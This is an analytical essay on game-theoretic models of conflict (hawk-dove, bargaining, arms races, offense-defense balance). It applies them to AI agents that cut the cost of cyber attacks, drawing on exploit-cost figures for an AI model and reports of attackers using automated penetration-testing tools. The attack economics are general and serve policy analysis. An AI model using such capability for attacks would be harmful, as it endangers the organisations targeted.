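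Suppose a driver gains 10 by speeding when no police are there and loses 40 when they are. Drivers are indifferent between speeding and obeying the limit when the police patrol 20% of the time. If a higher fine raises the loss to 90, a patrol rate of 10% is enough to make them indifferent. Harsher penalties reduce speeding at first, but the police respond by patrolling less, until speeding returns to its old level. That level depends on what makes patrolling worthwhile for the police.

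Tsebelis cited, as indirect support, a 1978 review for the US National Academy of Sciences in which Nagin found the evidence too weak to confirm that penalties deter crime. This is weak support, because we would expect the same finding if penalties had a modest effect that was hard to measure. The argument still exposes a limit of the extended game, whose formula for the hawk share treats expected retaliation, r, as fixed. If victims choose how hard to look for attackers, a harsher punishment may lead them to look less often, and r may hardly rise.

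Unlike the speeding game, chicken has two equilibria in which nobody randomizes. Either A attacks and B yields, or B attacks and A yields. Tsebelis stated the theorem for games with no such equilibria, and expected players in games with several to settle on one by using a common signal. The mixed equilibrium is calculated the same way in chicken, but the reason for expecting players to use it no longer applies.

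Selten had already given a stronger reason for doubt in *A Note on Evolutionarily Stable Strategies in Asymmetric Animal Conflicts*, first published in 1980. The paper proved that if two opponents always have different roles, such as owner and intruder, an evolutionarily stable strategy (ESS) can't involve randomizing. Teaching notes from the University of Helsinki give a short proof. Suppose the common strategy mixes hawk and dove in the role of owner. Both actions must then earn the same against intruders, so a mutant that always plays hawk as an owner does as well as everyone else. In a single population, such a mutant would do worse once it began to meet its own kind, which is how a mixed strategy can meet the second condition for an ESS. Here owners never meet owners, so the mutant is never at a disadvantage and the mixed strategy isn't an ESS.

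One group therefore tends towards hawk and the other towards dove, as happened in the experiment by Oprea and colleagues. This makes Tsebelis's effect a doubtful guide for rivals who know which role each of them has, as governments do. A fall in A's costs is more likely to matter when it takes C_A below V, because that removes the equilibrium in which A yields.

Later work has reopened the question of whether two groups can settle into a mixture. *Dynamical stability of evolutionarily stable strategy in asymmetric games* (2024) describes weaker definitions of stability, including one by Cressman, that allow it. In the model of *Sampling Dynamics and Stable Mixing in Hawk–Dove Games* (Arigapudi, Heller and Schreiber, 2021), players occasionally revise their actions after observing a few past interactions, and the two groups can converge to a mixture instead of separating into hawks and doves.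 *Stable mixing in Hawk–Dove Games under best experienced payoff dynamics* (Arigapudi and Heller, 2025) shows that this often happens when players judge each action by the payoffs from a few trials. But players who learn from such small samples needn't end up exactly indifferent between attacking and yielding, so a stable mixture wouldn't by itself restore Tsebelis's result.

### Who gives way

If mixtures don't last, one side has to yield, and the costs help determine which. In *The Logic of Asymmetric Contests*, Maynard Smith and Parker (1976) found that no mixture was stable in a hawk-dove game where both contestants know which of them is stronger. Suppose the stronger side wins two-thirds of fights and the resource is worth 10. When C is above 20, two conventions are stable: the weaker side yields to the stronger, or the stronger yields to the weaker. They called the second convention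 paradoxical. It can survive because even the stronger side loses on average by fighting an opponent who won't back down.

When C falls below 20, the stronger side does better by fighting. Any convention that protected the weaker side, such as respect for its ownership, then disappears, and only the convention favouring the stronger side remains. No fights occur until C falls below 5, when both sides fight. This threshold is lower than the 10 of an even contest because the weaker side has more reason to give up.

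An advantage for one side has a similar effect in the war of attrition. An equal fall in both sides' daily costs only lengthened the contest, but if only A's daily cost is halved, A is in the same position as a contestant who values the prize twice as much. Maynard Smith and Parker showed that it is then stable for the side with more to gain to persist and for the other to give up at once. The reverse is stable too, but a population that began by ignoring the difference would evolve towards the first arrangement. A fall in A's costs alone can therefore end the waste, but A then gets the whole resource.

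All of this requires both sides to know who has the advantage. Maynard Smith and Parker found that serious fights return when contestants have to estimate this and sometimes get it wrong, because both may believe they are stronger. A new weapon that is secret or untested creates this uncertainty, because its owner expects the other side to yield and the other side sees no reason to.

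## Bargaining before the fight

In the hawk-dove games so far, players could only attack or hold back. They couldn't offer each other a slightly larger share in return for peace. Governments and firms often can, and they have a reason to try, because a fight destroys something they could otherwise have divided. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) argues that the central puzzle about war is why rational states don't avoid this loss by agreeing beforehand on the division that a war would probably produce.

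### The settlements that beat fighting

Suppose A and B are dividing $100. Either can start a war, which costs each side $20 and gives each an even chance of winning everything. War is worth $30 to each, so both prefer any split that gives each more than $30. More generally, let p be A's chance of winning, and let c_A and c_B be the two sides' costs of war as fractions of the prize. Both prefer peace if A's share lies between p − c_A and p + c_B. The width of this range is the sum of the two costs.

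Cheaper war therefore narrows the range. If war costs each side only $5, acceptable splits run from $45 to $55. Some range remains as long as war costs something, and if both sides are risk-averse, some remains even when war costs nothing. Two hawks in the basic game lose C between them, so the range is C wide. With V = 10 and C = 5, both sides attack in equilibrium and expect 2.5 each, although both would do better with any split that gave each side between 2.5 and 7.5.

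Fearon's result assumes that the parties can divide the prize, or make a side payment that has the same effect. It also assumes that neither side enjoys gambling and that there is a true probability of victory, even if they disagree about what it is. Under these assumptions, low costs alone can't explain a war. Fearon finds two further explanations convincing: private information that a side has a reason to misrepresent, and an inability to commit to a deal. An indivisible prize could also explain war in principle, but Fearon thinks that domestic politics is usually the reason a prize can't be split.

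Low costs do make some of these problems worse. In the example, war costs each side $20, so if both are certain of victory, each values war at $80 and no split of $100 can satisfy them. Agreement is impossible whenever their estimated chances of winning add up to more than 140%. If war costs each side $5, the limit falls to 110%, so a little optimism on both sides is enough to prevent agreement. In 1904, Russian leaders thought they would almost certainly defeat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put the odds at fifty-fifty. The Japanese knew much more about both armies, but the Russians would have had no reason to believe them, and explaining how Japan planned to win would have made the plan less likely to work.

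Uncertainty about the other side's costs works differently. In this example, the chance of war depends on whose costs fall. Suppose A makes a single take-it-or-leave-it demand. A's cost of war is $20, and A knows only that B's cost is equally likely to be any amount up to $40. A's best demand is $60, which B rejects if its cost is below $10, so there is a 25% chance of war. If both sides' costs fall to a quarter of their original level, A demands $52.50 and the chance of war is still 25%. If only A's cost falls to a quarter, A demands $67.50 and the chance rises to about 44%. If only B's costs fall to a quarter, A no longer risks war and demands $50, which B always accepts.

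In *Causes of War*, Baliga and Sjöström (2024) point out that this kind of war depends on the bargaining procedure. When the balance of power is known and only costs are private, a mediator can propose shares in proportion to military strength, which both sides will prefer to war whatever their costs. When military strength itself is private, no procedure can guarantee peace, because strong states must get better terms, so weak ones would pretend to be strong.

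Cheap war most directly aggravates the commitment problem. Fearon illustrates this problem with two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than face each other in a gunfight, but each would most like to shoot the other in the back. In the $100 example, suppose whoever strikes first wins 60% of the time. If war costs each side $20, a first strike is worth $40, and an even split is safe because neither side gains by breaking it. If war costs each side $5, a first strike is worth $55. No division of $100 gives both sides that much, so under any agreement at least one side would gain by attacking. An agreement can enforce itself here only if each side's cost of war, as a fraction of the prize, is at least as large as the first-mover advantage.

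### Challenge, then concede or fight

*The Strategy and Technology of Conflict* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2019) builds bargaining into the hawk-dove game. In the symmetric version, two equally strong players each hold half of a territory. Each privately learns its own launch cost, k, which can be negative if, for example, a leader gains at home by looking tough. The players then decide simultaneously whether to challenge the existing division by moving to seize a larger share.

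If neither side challenges, nothing changes. If both do, they fight, and each has an even chance of taking everything. If only one does, the other sees the claim and either concedes it or fights. The challenger can't back down, and it wins such a fight with probability 1/2 + θ, where θ is the first-mover advantage. (In the first section's contest formula, θ was instead a multiplier on the attacker's spending.) A fight costs each side φ, with the whole territory worth 1, so φ corresponds to C/(2V).

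Working backwards gives the solution. A defender who resists a lone challenger expects 1/2 − θ − φ, and so concedes any claim that leaves it a share worth at least that much. Call the smallest such share η. It is zero if φ + θ is 1/2 or more, since resisting is then no better than losing everything. The challenger claims exactly 1 − η, because a smaller claim would give land away and a larger one would bring a fight. Let u be the value that a player puts on a share. The payoffs to the player named on the left are then:

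| | Against a hawk | Against a dove |
|---|---|---|
| Hawk | 1/2 − φ − k | u(1 − η) − k |
| Dove | u(η) | u(1/2) |

In this model, conflict occurs only when both sides challenge. The other difference from the original matrix is that a dove may keep something when it meets a hawk, and how much it keeps depends on the cost of conflict.

Each player challenges if its launch cost is below some cutoff. Baliga and Sjöström assume that launch costs vary widely, so that some players would challenge whatever they expected their opponent to do and others never would. The game then has only one equilibrium, so the question of which player backs down in chicken doesn't arise.

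In their Proposition 2, a higher cost of conflict, φ, makes conflict between symmetric players more likely if φ + θ is below 1/2 and less likely if the sum is above 1/2. A technology that steadily lowers the cost of conflict from a high level therefore first raises the risk of conflict and then reduces it.

### Why cheaper conflict can lower the risk

Defenders concede more when conflict is more costly. While φ + θ is below 1/2, a dove keeps a share worth exactly what it would get by resisting. A rise in φ therefore hurts a player who concedes to a hawk as much as one who fights a hawk, so challenging a hawk is better than conceding by θ, whatever the value of φ. Against a dove, a higher φ lets the challenger demand more land, which makes challenging more tempting. Once φ + θ passes 1/2, the defender gives up everything, so a further rise in φ can't increase the demand and only makes a fight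 between two challengers worse.

With no first-mover advantage, the turning point is φ = 1/2, or equivalently C = V. In the basic game, everyone fights once C falls below V. In the bargaining game, defenders also become willing to fight rather than lose everything, but the challenger sees this and asks for less.

In a numerical example, the value of a share is its square root, so each extra piece of land is worth less than the one before, and θ = 0.1. The turning point is then φ = 0.4, below which the defender keeps a share of (0.4 − φ)². The chance of conflict also depends on launch costs, and the table is calculated with k equally likely to take any value from −0.2 to 0.8.

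| Conflict cost φ | Share claimed | Chance that each side challenges | Chance of conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 100% | 35% | 12.5% |
| 0.5 | 100% | 38% | 14.5% |
| 0.4 | 100% | 41% | 17.1% |
| 0.2 | 96% | 40% | 16.2% |
| 0.1 | 91% | 39% | 15.2% |
| near 0 | 84% | 37% | 13.6% |

The decline below the turning point is slight. A challenger who can already claim 91% of the territory gains little from a few per cent more, so changes in φ hardly affect its decision. The larger difference from the hawk-dove game is in total damage. Two sides that fight lose 2φ between them, so the expected loss per encounter falls from 0.15 at φ = 0.6 to 0.137 at 0.4 and 0.03 at 0.1. In the basic game, damage rose until C reached V because the number of fights grew so fast. Here, challenges increase too slowly to outweigh the smaller damage from each fight.

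The reversal applies only to φ. If φ stays at 0.1 and every launch cost falls by 0.1, the chance of conflict rises from 15% to 23%. If instead the first-mover advantage rises from 0.1 to 0.2, the chance rises to 19%. Lower launch costs and a larger first-mover advantage make conflict more likely in this model too, so a technology that makes fights less costly but also easier to start could easily raise the risk on balance.

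Baliga and Sjöström suggest that the left-hand side of the curve, where costlier conflict brings more challenges, helps explain why the Cold War had so many provocations and proxy wars. During the Berlin crisis, an American visitor asked Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, whether Berlin was worth a war. Khrushchev said it wasn't, but added that the West would have to be the one to cross a frontier. The story fits the model's idea of a challenge, which leaves the other side to choose between conceding and fighting. But it is weak evidence for the model, which would also have been consistent with a quieter Cold War at a still higher φ.

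The result holds only if the target can see the challenge and give in to it, as with the occupation of a disputed island or blackmail. A thief who takes goods unseen gives the owner no chance to concede, so the owner's fear of a fight doesn't affect how much the thief takes. Both sides must also know φ and θ. If challengers didn't know defenders' costs of conflict, they would sometimes ask for too much, and lone challenges could end in fights, as in the take-it-or-leave-it example.

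The basic model also covers only one period. In a two-period example with θ = 0, Baliga and Sjöström let a player who loses land in the first period try to recover it in the second. Players who care only about the present each challenge with 20% probability, which gives a 4% chance of conflict. Players who care equally about both periods do not challenge in the first period, because taking land would create a more aggressive neighbour. This restraint weakens if the initial division is very unequal or if land taken today adds to military strength tomorrow.

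When a technology strengthens one side, the risk of a fight can again rise and then fall. Suppose each side holds territory in proportion to its strength, so that both are equally likely to challenge. If the weaker side then gains a little strength, it challenges more often, which raises the risk by more than the other side's greater caution lowers it. If it gains much more, the formerly stronger side rarely resists. A large transfer of territory then takes place without a fight, as in the earlier example where only one player's losses fell.

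### When fear feeds on itself

In most of these cases, a player who expects an attack becomes less willing to attack, as in the game of chicken. Economists call such actions strategic substitutes. Actions are strategic complements if expecting an attack makes a player more willing to attack, as in the Stag Hunt that Jervis used to describe fear.

When challenges are strategic complements, they can set off a cascade. A few players have launch costs so low that they will challenge whatever they expect their opponent to do. Players with slightly higher costs would prefer to hold back, but the risk of meeting one of those few makes challenging the better choice. This raises the risk of being challenged, which can lead players with still higher costs to challenge too. Restraint can spread in the same way from players who will never challenge, so the outcome depends on how launch costs are distributed.

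Baliga and Sjöström show that actions are complements only if conflict does little harm and the first-mover advantage, θ, is large. A large θ makes it worse to be the dove when the other side attacks, but it also makes attacking a dove more rewarding. The fear of being attacked outweighs the temptation to attack because players with diminishing returns to land care more about keeping their own half than about taking the other. If they would rather gamble for the whole, perhaps because dividing it would be humiliating, the temptation is always stronger and the game stays like chicken.

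With square-root utility, fear can dominate only if φ is below about 0.21. At φ = 0.1, a lone challenger must also win about 79% of fights for this to happen, and that threshold falls only to about 76% as φ approaches zero. With θ = 0.1, as in the table, actions are therefore substitutes at every level of cost. A fall in φ can cause a spiral of fear only if the first-mover advantage is also large.

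These thresholds assume that the victim of a first move can still concede. Baliga and Sjöström's 2024 survey also describes a game in which playing hawk means launching a surprise attack, so the victim can no longer concede. Fear can then lead every type of player to attack, even though all would prefer mutual peace. Baliga and Sjöström (2019) note that actions in such a game can be strategic complements even when conflict is very costly. When judging a new weapon, it therefore matters whether its first use makes a demand or starts a war that is already certain.

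### Cheaper arms

In *Strategic Militarization, Deterrence and Wars* (Jackson and Morelli, 2007), two countries buy arms in each period, see what the other has bought, and then decide whether to attack. Buying arms raises a country's chance of winning but reduces its consumption. A war ends the game, and the winner takes part of the loser's future income. In the main version, the two sides can't negotiate a binding peace.

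Their results partly support the simple prediction about cheap war. Suppose each country earns 100 per period and values each period half as much as the one before. The winner of a war gains half of the loser's future income, the loser keeps nothing, and each side's chance of winning equals its share of all arms. If war costs each country 50 or more, peace without any arms is stable. If war costs each 12.5 or less, there is an equilibrium in which both spend 37.5 on arms and fight immediately. They prefer this to peace because staying at peace would mean paying for the same arms in every period.

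Between those two costs, neither peace nor war is certain, and countries randomize over how much to arm. Jackson and Morelli prove that countries must then use three kinds of arsenal. Doves arm lightly and are sometimes attacked, while hawks arm heavily and attack doves. Deterrent arsenals are large enough to discourage an attack by hawks but aren't worth buying for use against doves. Without deterrents, countries would gain so much from attacking that none would remain a dove.

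In a simplified version with one arsenal of each kind, cheaper hawk arsenals make war less likely. A hawk pays more for arms than a country with a deterrent arsenal and recovers the difference only when it meets a dove. The share of doves therefore settles where

share of doves × gain from attacking one = extra cost of a hawk arsenal.

If attacking a dove brings an average gain of 40 and a hawk arsenal costs 10 more than a deterrent, 25% of countries must be doves. If the extra cost falls to 6, only 15% must be doves. The share of hawks doesn't change, because it depends on what keeps countries willing to be doves. With 20% hawks, the chance that a hawk meets a dove falls from 10% to 6% per period.

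This is the same indifference argument that Tsebelis applied to speeding and policing, and it has the same weakness, because it works only if countries adjust until all three arsenals give the same payoff. Jackson and Morelli suggest reading the probabilities as the shares of countries with each arsenal, which is easier to believe than governments choosing their arsenals at random.

The result also doesn't mean that cheaper arms always bring peace. Cheaper dove arsenals make war more likely, and a fall in the price of deterrent arsenals has no clear effect. Jackson and Morelli make no claim about how the chance of war changes with its direct cost inside the middle range. The most important assumption for cheap attack is that a hawk's or a deterrent's weapons also protect their owner. Tanks and trained troops can do that, but stolen passwords only help a country attack, not defend itself,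 so making such tools cheaper needn't move anyone towards deterrence.

Jackson and Morelli then add a chance that a binding settlement will be possible once both sides have armed. A dove can then pay a hawk just enough to prevent an attack. As this chance increases, war becomes less common overall, but the share of hawks rises. Hawks gain nothing from a settlement, since the payment only matches what they would have expected from war. Doves do gain, so they must meet hawks more often for the three arsenals to give equal expected payoffs. Up to a threshold, expected welfare stays the same even though there are fewer wars, and war is more likely whenever negotiation is impossible.

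### When attack gets easier

The models so far separate the cost of a fight from the ease of winning one. Fearon (2018), in *Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy*, includes the ease of winning through its effect on what states spend to stay at peace. Two states repeatedly choose how much to arm and whether to attack. Arms deter attacks, can be used to take territory, and influence how the states settle other disputes. The states can save money by limiting their arms, but only as long as neither becomes weak enough to invite an attack.

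Deterrence is partly self-defeating in this model. Spending on arms makes peace less attractive to a state compared with a war that would end the rivalry. Its rival must then arm more heavily to deter it, which makes peace less attractive to the rival too. Peace can therefore be expensive even when each side knows what the other wants.

In *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, Bressler, Trager and Dafoe extend Fearon's model to cases in which war breaks out. They find that welfare follows a U shape as attack gets easier. It is highest when defence has a strong advantage, because a small army can then deter an invasion. As the advantage shrinks, peace requires more arms, until no affordable army can deter an attack and war becomes certain. Welfare is lowest in this middle region. If attack becomes easier still, welfare rises again, but not to its level under strong defence.

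Two things produce the recovery. Let m be the multiplier on the attacker's spending on arms in the contest formula from the first section. When the two sides are equally armed and m = 1, a 1% increase in the attacker's arms raises its chance of winning by about 0.25 percentage points. When m = 9, the gain is only 0.09 points, because being the attacker matters much more than the size of the army. States that value present consumption therefore spend less on arms. Wars also become shorter as m rises. Bressler and colleagues assume that each military operation ends in stalemate with probability 1/(m + 1), so a war lasts an average of four operations when m is one third, two when m is 1 and 1.1 when m is 9.

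They compare two of Napoleon's campaigns to illustrate both effects. Napoleon invaded Austria in 1805 with 210,000 men and took Vienna in just over two months. Before invading Russia in 1812, where distance and poor land favoured the defender, he spent half a year assembling 685,000 men, most of whom died, deserted or were captured. The comparison fits the claim about the size and length of wars. It doesn't show that quick victories ended the need for arms, since Austria survived 1805 and Napoleon was at war with Prussia the following year.

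That matters because the model assumes that the loser disappears and the winner never needs arms again. Bressler and colleagues cite the unification of Japan around 1600, when large professional armies and siege cannon allowed the whole country to be conquered after more than a century of war, and a long peace followed. But they also describe how Toyotomi Hideyoshi, one of the unifiers, had an expensive army with no enemies left at home and used it to invade Korea in 1592. That war killed at least hundreds of thousands of people.

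The U-shape also requires the cost of war to be low enough. If war is so costly that even a certain victory would leave the winner worse off than peace, nobody attacks, however easy attacking becomes. Bressler and colleagues call this the Pyrrhic victory condition and suggest that nuclear weapons may now satisfy it for much of the world. A technology that only made attack easier would then do little harm, but one that also lowered the cost of war could remove this protection. States near that limit therefore have more to fear from falling war costs than either the bargaining range or Proposition 2 alone implies.

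Few cheap attacks come close to eliminating a rival. A state that steals designs or damages a factory leaves its victim able to rearm and strike back, so both sides go on paying for defence. Without the gain from ending the rivalry, there is little reason to expect that making attack even easier would improve matters. The rising cost of deterrence on the other side of the U doesn't depend on conquest in the same way, because it requires only that the victim has something worth taking and must spend more to keep it.

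## Cyber operations and AI agents

A cyber attack seldom starts a fight. The intruder copies data or locks a computer system, and the victim usually repairs the damage instead of striking back. The loss from a fight, C, therefore matters less here than the launch cost k, the chance of success s and the expected retaliation r. AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks without a person directing each step, can change all three.

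### Launch cost, success chance and retaliation

Until recently, a serious cyberattack took many hours of skilled work. Murphy and Stone (2025) argue in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* that the need for this work limited the number of attacks more than any shortage of vulnerable organisations did. Attackers had to choose a target, find a weakness and work their way through an unfamiliar network. Few people had the skills, and many of those who did could earn a good living legally.

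An attacker who uses software pays a fixed cost F to build or obtain it, and a further m for each attempt. Over n attempts, the average cost per attempt is F/n + m, which approaches m as n grows. When people carry out the attempts, m includes their time, and the tenth attempt may take nearly as long as the first. When the attempts are automated, m is mostly the price of computing, and the attacker can run many copies of the software at once. If the software is free to download, F is small too.

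Suppose a successful attack earns $20,000 and one attempt in a hundred succeeds, so an attempt earns $200 on average. An attempt that takes 20 hours of work at $50 an hour costs $1,000 and isn't worth making. If software can make the same attempt for $20, the attacker makes an average profit of $180. The break-even chance of success falls from 5% to 0.1%, so attackers can profit from many targets they used to ignore.

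Leaving punishment aside, an attacker who spends k on each attempt and succeeds with probability s spends k/s per success on average, so doubling s saves as much as halving k. But repeated attempts on one target aren't independent, because a system without the weakness an attacker is looking for will resist the thousandth attempt as well as the first. Cheap attempts are therefore most useful to attackers who can spread them over many targets.

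The effect on expected retaliation, r, is less certain. Murphy and Stone note that investigators have identified many attackers from human traces, such as how they design their tools or reuse old code. An attacker who uses the same automated tool as everyone else leaves fewer of these traces. In late 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *FBI warns AI helping hackers automate attacks on US targets*, American officials increasingly suspected that hackers affiliated with China had used a tool called Artex to break into systems used by the CIA, the FBI and the Department of Agriculture. US agencies haven't publicly confirmed this, and China denies it. Anyone can download Artex, so its use alone doesn't identify the attacker.

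Automation also spreads the risk of a single arrest over thousands of attempts, which lowers r for each attempt. But so many attempts also give investigators more chances to find a mistake.

### What an attempt costs

The best recent cost figures come from tests of Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model that Anthropic announced in April 2026. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) ran it about a thousand times to search the code of OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for flaws. The runs cost less than $20,000 in total, or under $20 each. They uncovered a flaw that had gone unnoticed for 27 years and produced several dozen other findings.

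The run that found the 27-year-old flaw cost less than $50, but, as Carlini and colleagues stress, nobody could have known beforehand which run would succeed. The total cost of the runs is therefore the better guide, and it works out at a few hundred dollars per finding. Several hundred runs on FFmpeg, a widely used video-processing program, cost about $10,000 and also found several important flaws.

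To use a flaw, an attacker needs an exploit, which is a working method of taking advantage of it. In one test, Mythos Preview started from a report of a known flaw in Linux and built an exploit in half a day for less than $1,000. Murphy and Stone cite a 2017 study by Ablon and Bogart in which skilled people took about three weeks on average to turn a flaw into an exploit. At an assumed wage of $100 an hour, three working weeks would cost $12,000. The comparison is rough because the flaws were different and some are much harder to exploit than others.

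Carlini and colleagues also measured how often attempts to write exploits succeeded. Anthropic's earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, produced working exploits for flaws in the Firefox browser only twice in several hundred attempts. When they repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it succeeded 181 times. If both models made the same number of attempts at the same cost per attempt, the cost per working exploit fell about ninetyfold. The newer model also reduced the skill needed. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked it for an exploit in the evening and had a working one the next morning.

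These figures don't measure the cost of a whole attack. The model worked on isolated copies of software, usually with access to the source code. A real intruder also has to reach the target, avoid detection and find a way to profit. But many intruders don't need a new flaw, because they can use a leaked password or a badly configured service. The launch cost of a simple attack may therefore be well below Anthropic's figures, and that of a difficult one far above them.

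Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines about fifteen tests, most of which measure how well a model builds exploits, into one scale. On this scale, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of three to thirteen months. The practical gain in finding flaws was less clear. The number of serious flaws recorded by 21 organisations was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But these organisations had received the model through Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for securing important software, which offered up to $100 million in credits, and they may have found more flaws simply because they searched more.

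One of Epoch AI's examples supports that doubt. Mythos Preview found only one minor flaw in curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data whose maintainers had already used several AI tools. Another example points the other way, although it measures time, not money. The security company Palo Alto Networks reported that leading AI models did a year's worth of penetration testing (authorised attempts to break into a system) in under three weeks. Epoch AI also found that Mythos Preview raised fewer false alarms than earlier models, which reduces the need for human checking, and that checking can be a large part of a search's cost.

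*AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) gives an earlier figure from a competition run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. Seven teams' automated systems searched 54 million lines of code, found 54 of 63 planted flaws and patched 43. They also found 18 real flaws that nobody had planted. The average cost was about $152 per task, whereas companies pay outsiders from hundreds to hundreds of thousands of dollars for reporting a flaw. Kathleen Fisher, a DARPA official, said the systems were very cheap compared with the time a person would need.

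Trail of Bits' *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* puts the cost per successful submission at $152. A submission could be a proof that a flaw existed, a patch or a report. In total, the teams spent $359,000 on computing and AI models, or about $5,000 for each of the 72 different flaws. That is much more than $152, partly because several teams found the same flaws. The tasks were defensive, so the figure is evidence that defenders' work is getting cheaper too.

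The cost of launching a cyber operation varies too widely for a single number to represent it. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) cites cost estimates for offensive operations that vary by six orders of magnitude. Automation has clearly made some steps cheaper, but how much it reduces the cost of a whole operation depends on how much of the work those steps made up.

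### Whether attacks have risen

Cheaper attempts should lead to more of them. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) publishes counts for each year to the end of August. The first row below comes from Infosecurity Magazine (2025) and the second from ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’*.

| Year to August | Reports received | Incidents needing NCSC support | Nationally significant incidents |
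|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 1,727 | 429 | 204 |
| 2026 | 1,831 | 337 | 80 |

Reports rose by 6%, but nationally significant incidents fell by 61%. The year before, those incidents had more than doubled from 89, so the series is erratic, and the NCSC may also have changed what it counts as significant. According to ITPro's *'Depressingly familiar'*, a government survey found that 43% of British businesses had a breach or attack in 2025–26, about the same as a year earlier. The share hit by ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, fell from 3% to 1%. British figures up to August 2026 therefore don't show a surge.

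They may look different for the following months. On 24 November 2026 the NCSC reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. UA.News' *UK cyber centre reports sharp rise in AI-driven attacks* notes that the rise coincided with the appearance of free automated penetration-testing tools, including Artex and Cairn, which attackers have repurposed. According to the NCSC statement quoted in Folha de Pernambuco's *Reino Unido registra aumento de ataques cibernéticos orientados por IA desde setembro*, the weaknesses are not new and the tools are common. Attackers have become faster and more persistent, at low cost.

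That description fits a fall in k better than it fits more sophisticated attacks. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools* lists the basic weaknesses involved, such as default passwords and badly configured systems. In 2025 the NCSC forecast that by 2027 AI would almost certainly increase the volume of attacks on systems without the latest security fixes. The volume did increase, but the agency found that the autumn attackers mostly relied on weaknesses that no software update would have removed. Its statement didn't give the number of incidents, so the size of the increase is unknown.

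Companies in Japan must report breaches of personal data within three to five days of discovering them. *Double Trouble* (2026), on Nippon.com, cites published Japanese figures showing 830 breaches through unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 in each month from April to June. That is about 52 a day, up from fewer than 7. The total from April to mid-October was 2,094, compared with 1,256 in the whole of the previous fiscal year.

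These are counts of reports, and one attack can produce many. If criminals break into a cloud provider, each of its customers may have to file its own report. The Straits Times' *Millions of personal records in Japan, South Korea exposed* describes an attack on the provider IDC Frontier that disabled services for 495 clients. A company needn't report an outage as a data breach unless personal data is affected, but the attack shows how many organisations a single intrusion can reach. A few attacks on providers could account for a large part of an increase of several hundred reports.

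Still, a separate count by a Japanese research institute also rose sharply. It recorded 193 incidents in October, 138% more than in September and over four times as many as in June, according to TRT Haber's *Financial Times* summary. But the trend depends on what is counted. Japan received 19,417 reports of personal data breaches of every kind in fiscal year 2025, fewer than the year before, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Logs over 19,000 Personal Data Breaches in FY 2025*. Many of those cases involved hospitals or companies that sent documents to the wrong person.

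The FBI warned on 5 December 2026 that attackers had been using AI tools against critical infrastructure, government and law enforcement since at least October. Mynet's *FBI'dan yapay zeka uyarısı geldi* notes that the warning did not name victims or give the number of incidents, and that people still directed the tools. Attackers began using the tool Artex within weeks of its publication in July. According to an earlier FBI advisory, described in Habertürk's *FBI'dan siber saldırı uyarısı*, Artex could cut the time from choosing a target to gaining privileged access to under three hours. In one October campaign, attackers who had compromised a single supplier tried to log in to more than 2,250 of its customers' systems.

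These counts can't show how much of the increase AI caused. War is an obvious rival explanation. *FBI working with private sector and US allies* (Combs, 2026) reports that Iran-backed attacks on the United States rose sharply after the US and Israel attacked Iran at the end of February. In the game's terms, the war gave Iran more to gain from attacking, which would increase attacks even if k had stayed the same. Better detection and more public attention can also increase reports without any change in attacks.

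An analyst cited by TRT Haber found that Japan had about half as many reported attacks per head as the United States from January to September, but 43% more in October. The same tools were available against both countries, so lower launch costs can't explain the difference unless Japanese systems were easier to break into or attackers had another reason to choose them.

Records of failed attempts would help separate the causes. If k falls, attackers should try more often, succeed in a smaller share of attempts and turn to less valuable targets. If s rises, a larger share of attempts should succeed. If a war gives attackers a new motive, attempts should concentrate on the countries involved. A count of successful breaches, such as Japan's, would be the same for a thousand attempts with a 10% success rate as for ten thousand with a 1% success rate.

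### Whether AI favours the attacker

Lohn collected nine arguments that cyberspace favours attackers, nine that it favours defenders, and 48 claims about the character of cyber conflict that Jervis and two co-authors had assembled. For example, attackers choose whom to strike and when, and need to succeed only once, while defenders design their own networks and can watch what happens inside them. Lohn then asked how AI would change each of these, found 44 effects pointing in different directions, and concluded that there is no single answer to whether AI will favour attack or defence.

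This is a useful warning against deciding the question from one advantage, but a list of effects doesn't show which are large. The answer may also depend on what "favours" means, as the extended game shows. With V = 10, C = 20 and r = 0, suppose that AI cuts the launch cost from 3 to 0.5 and also helps defenders, so that an attack's chance of success falls from 80% to 50%. The hawk share still rises from 10% to 20%, because the lower launch cost outweighs the extra failures. The number of successful attacks therefore goes up, even though each attack is more likely to fail.

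In *Tipping the Scales*, a report for the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security, Withers (2025) is more worried about attackers. Withers accepts that AI has mostly helped defenders so far and that the outcome isn't predetermined, but gives three reasons why the advantage could shift to attackers. The best AI may become so expensive to run that defenders can't use it on everything they own, whereas attackers can concentrate on one part. AI may carry out entire attacks at machine speed. And AI systems make mistakes, which matter less to an attacker who doesn't mind collateral damage.

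The 2026 cost figures weaken the first reason, at least for widely used software. If a search of OpenBSD costs less than $20,000, its users can easily split the cost, and a single fix protects them all. The reason remains stronger for mistakes specific to one organisation, such as an old password or an exposed server, because every organisation has to search for its own. The attackers of autumn 2026 exploited this kind of mistake.

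Murphy and Stone focus on the organisations most likely to make such mistakes, which they call trailing-edge organisations. These run old software and spend little on security. They cite a UK government survey in which 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks, 40% used two-factor authentication and 19% had trained staff in security during the past year. This neglect may have been a reasonable gamble while skilled attackers had better targets and breaking in would not have been worth their effort.

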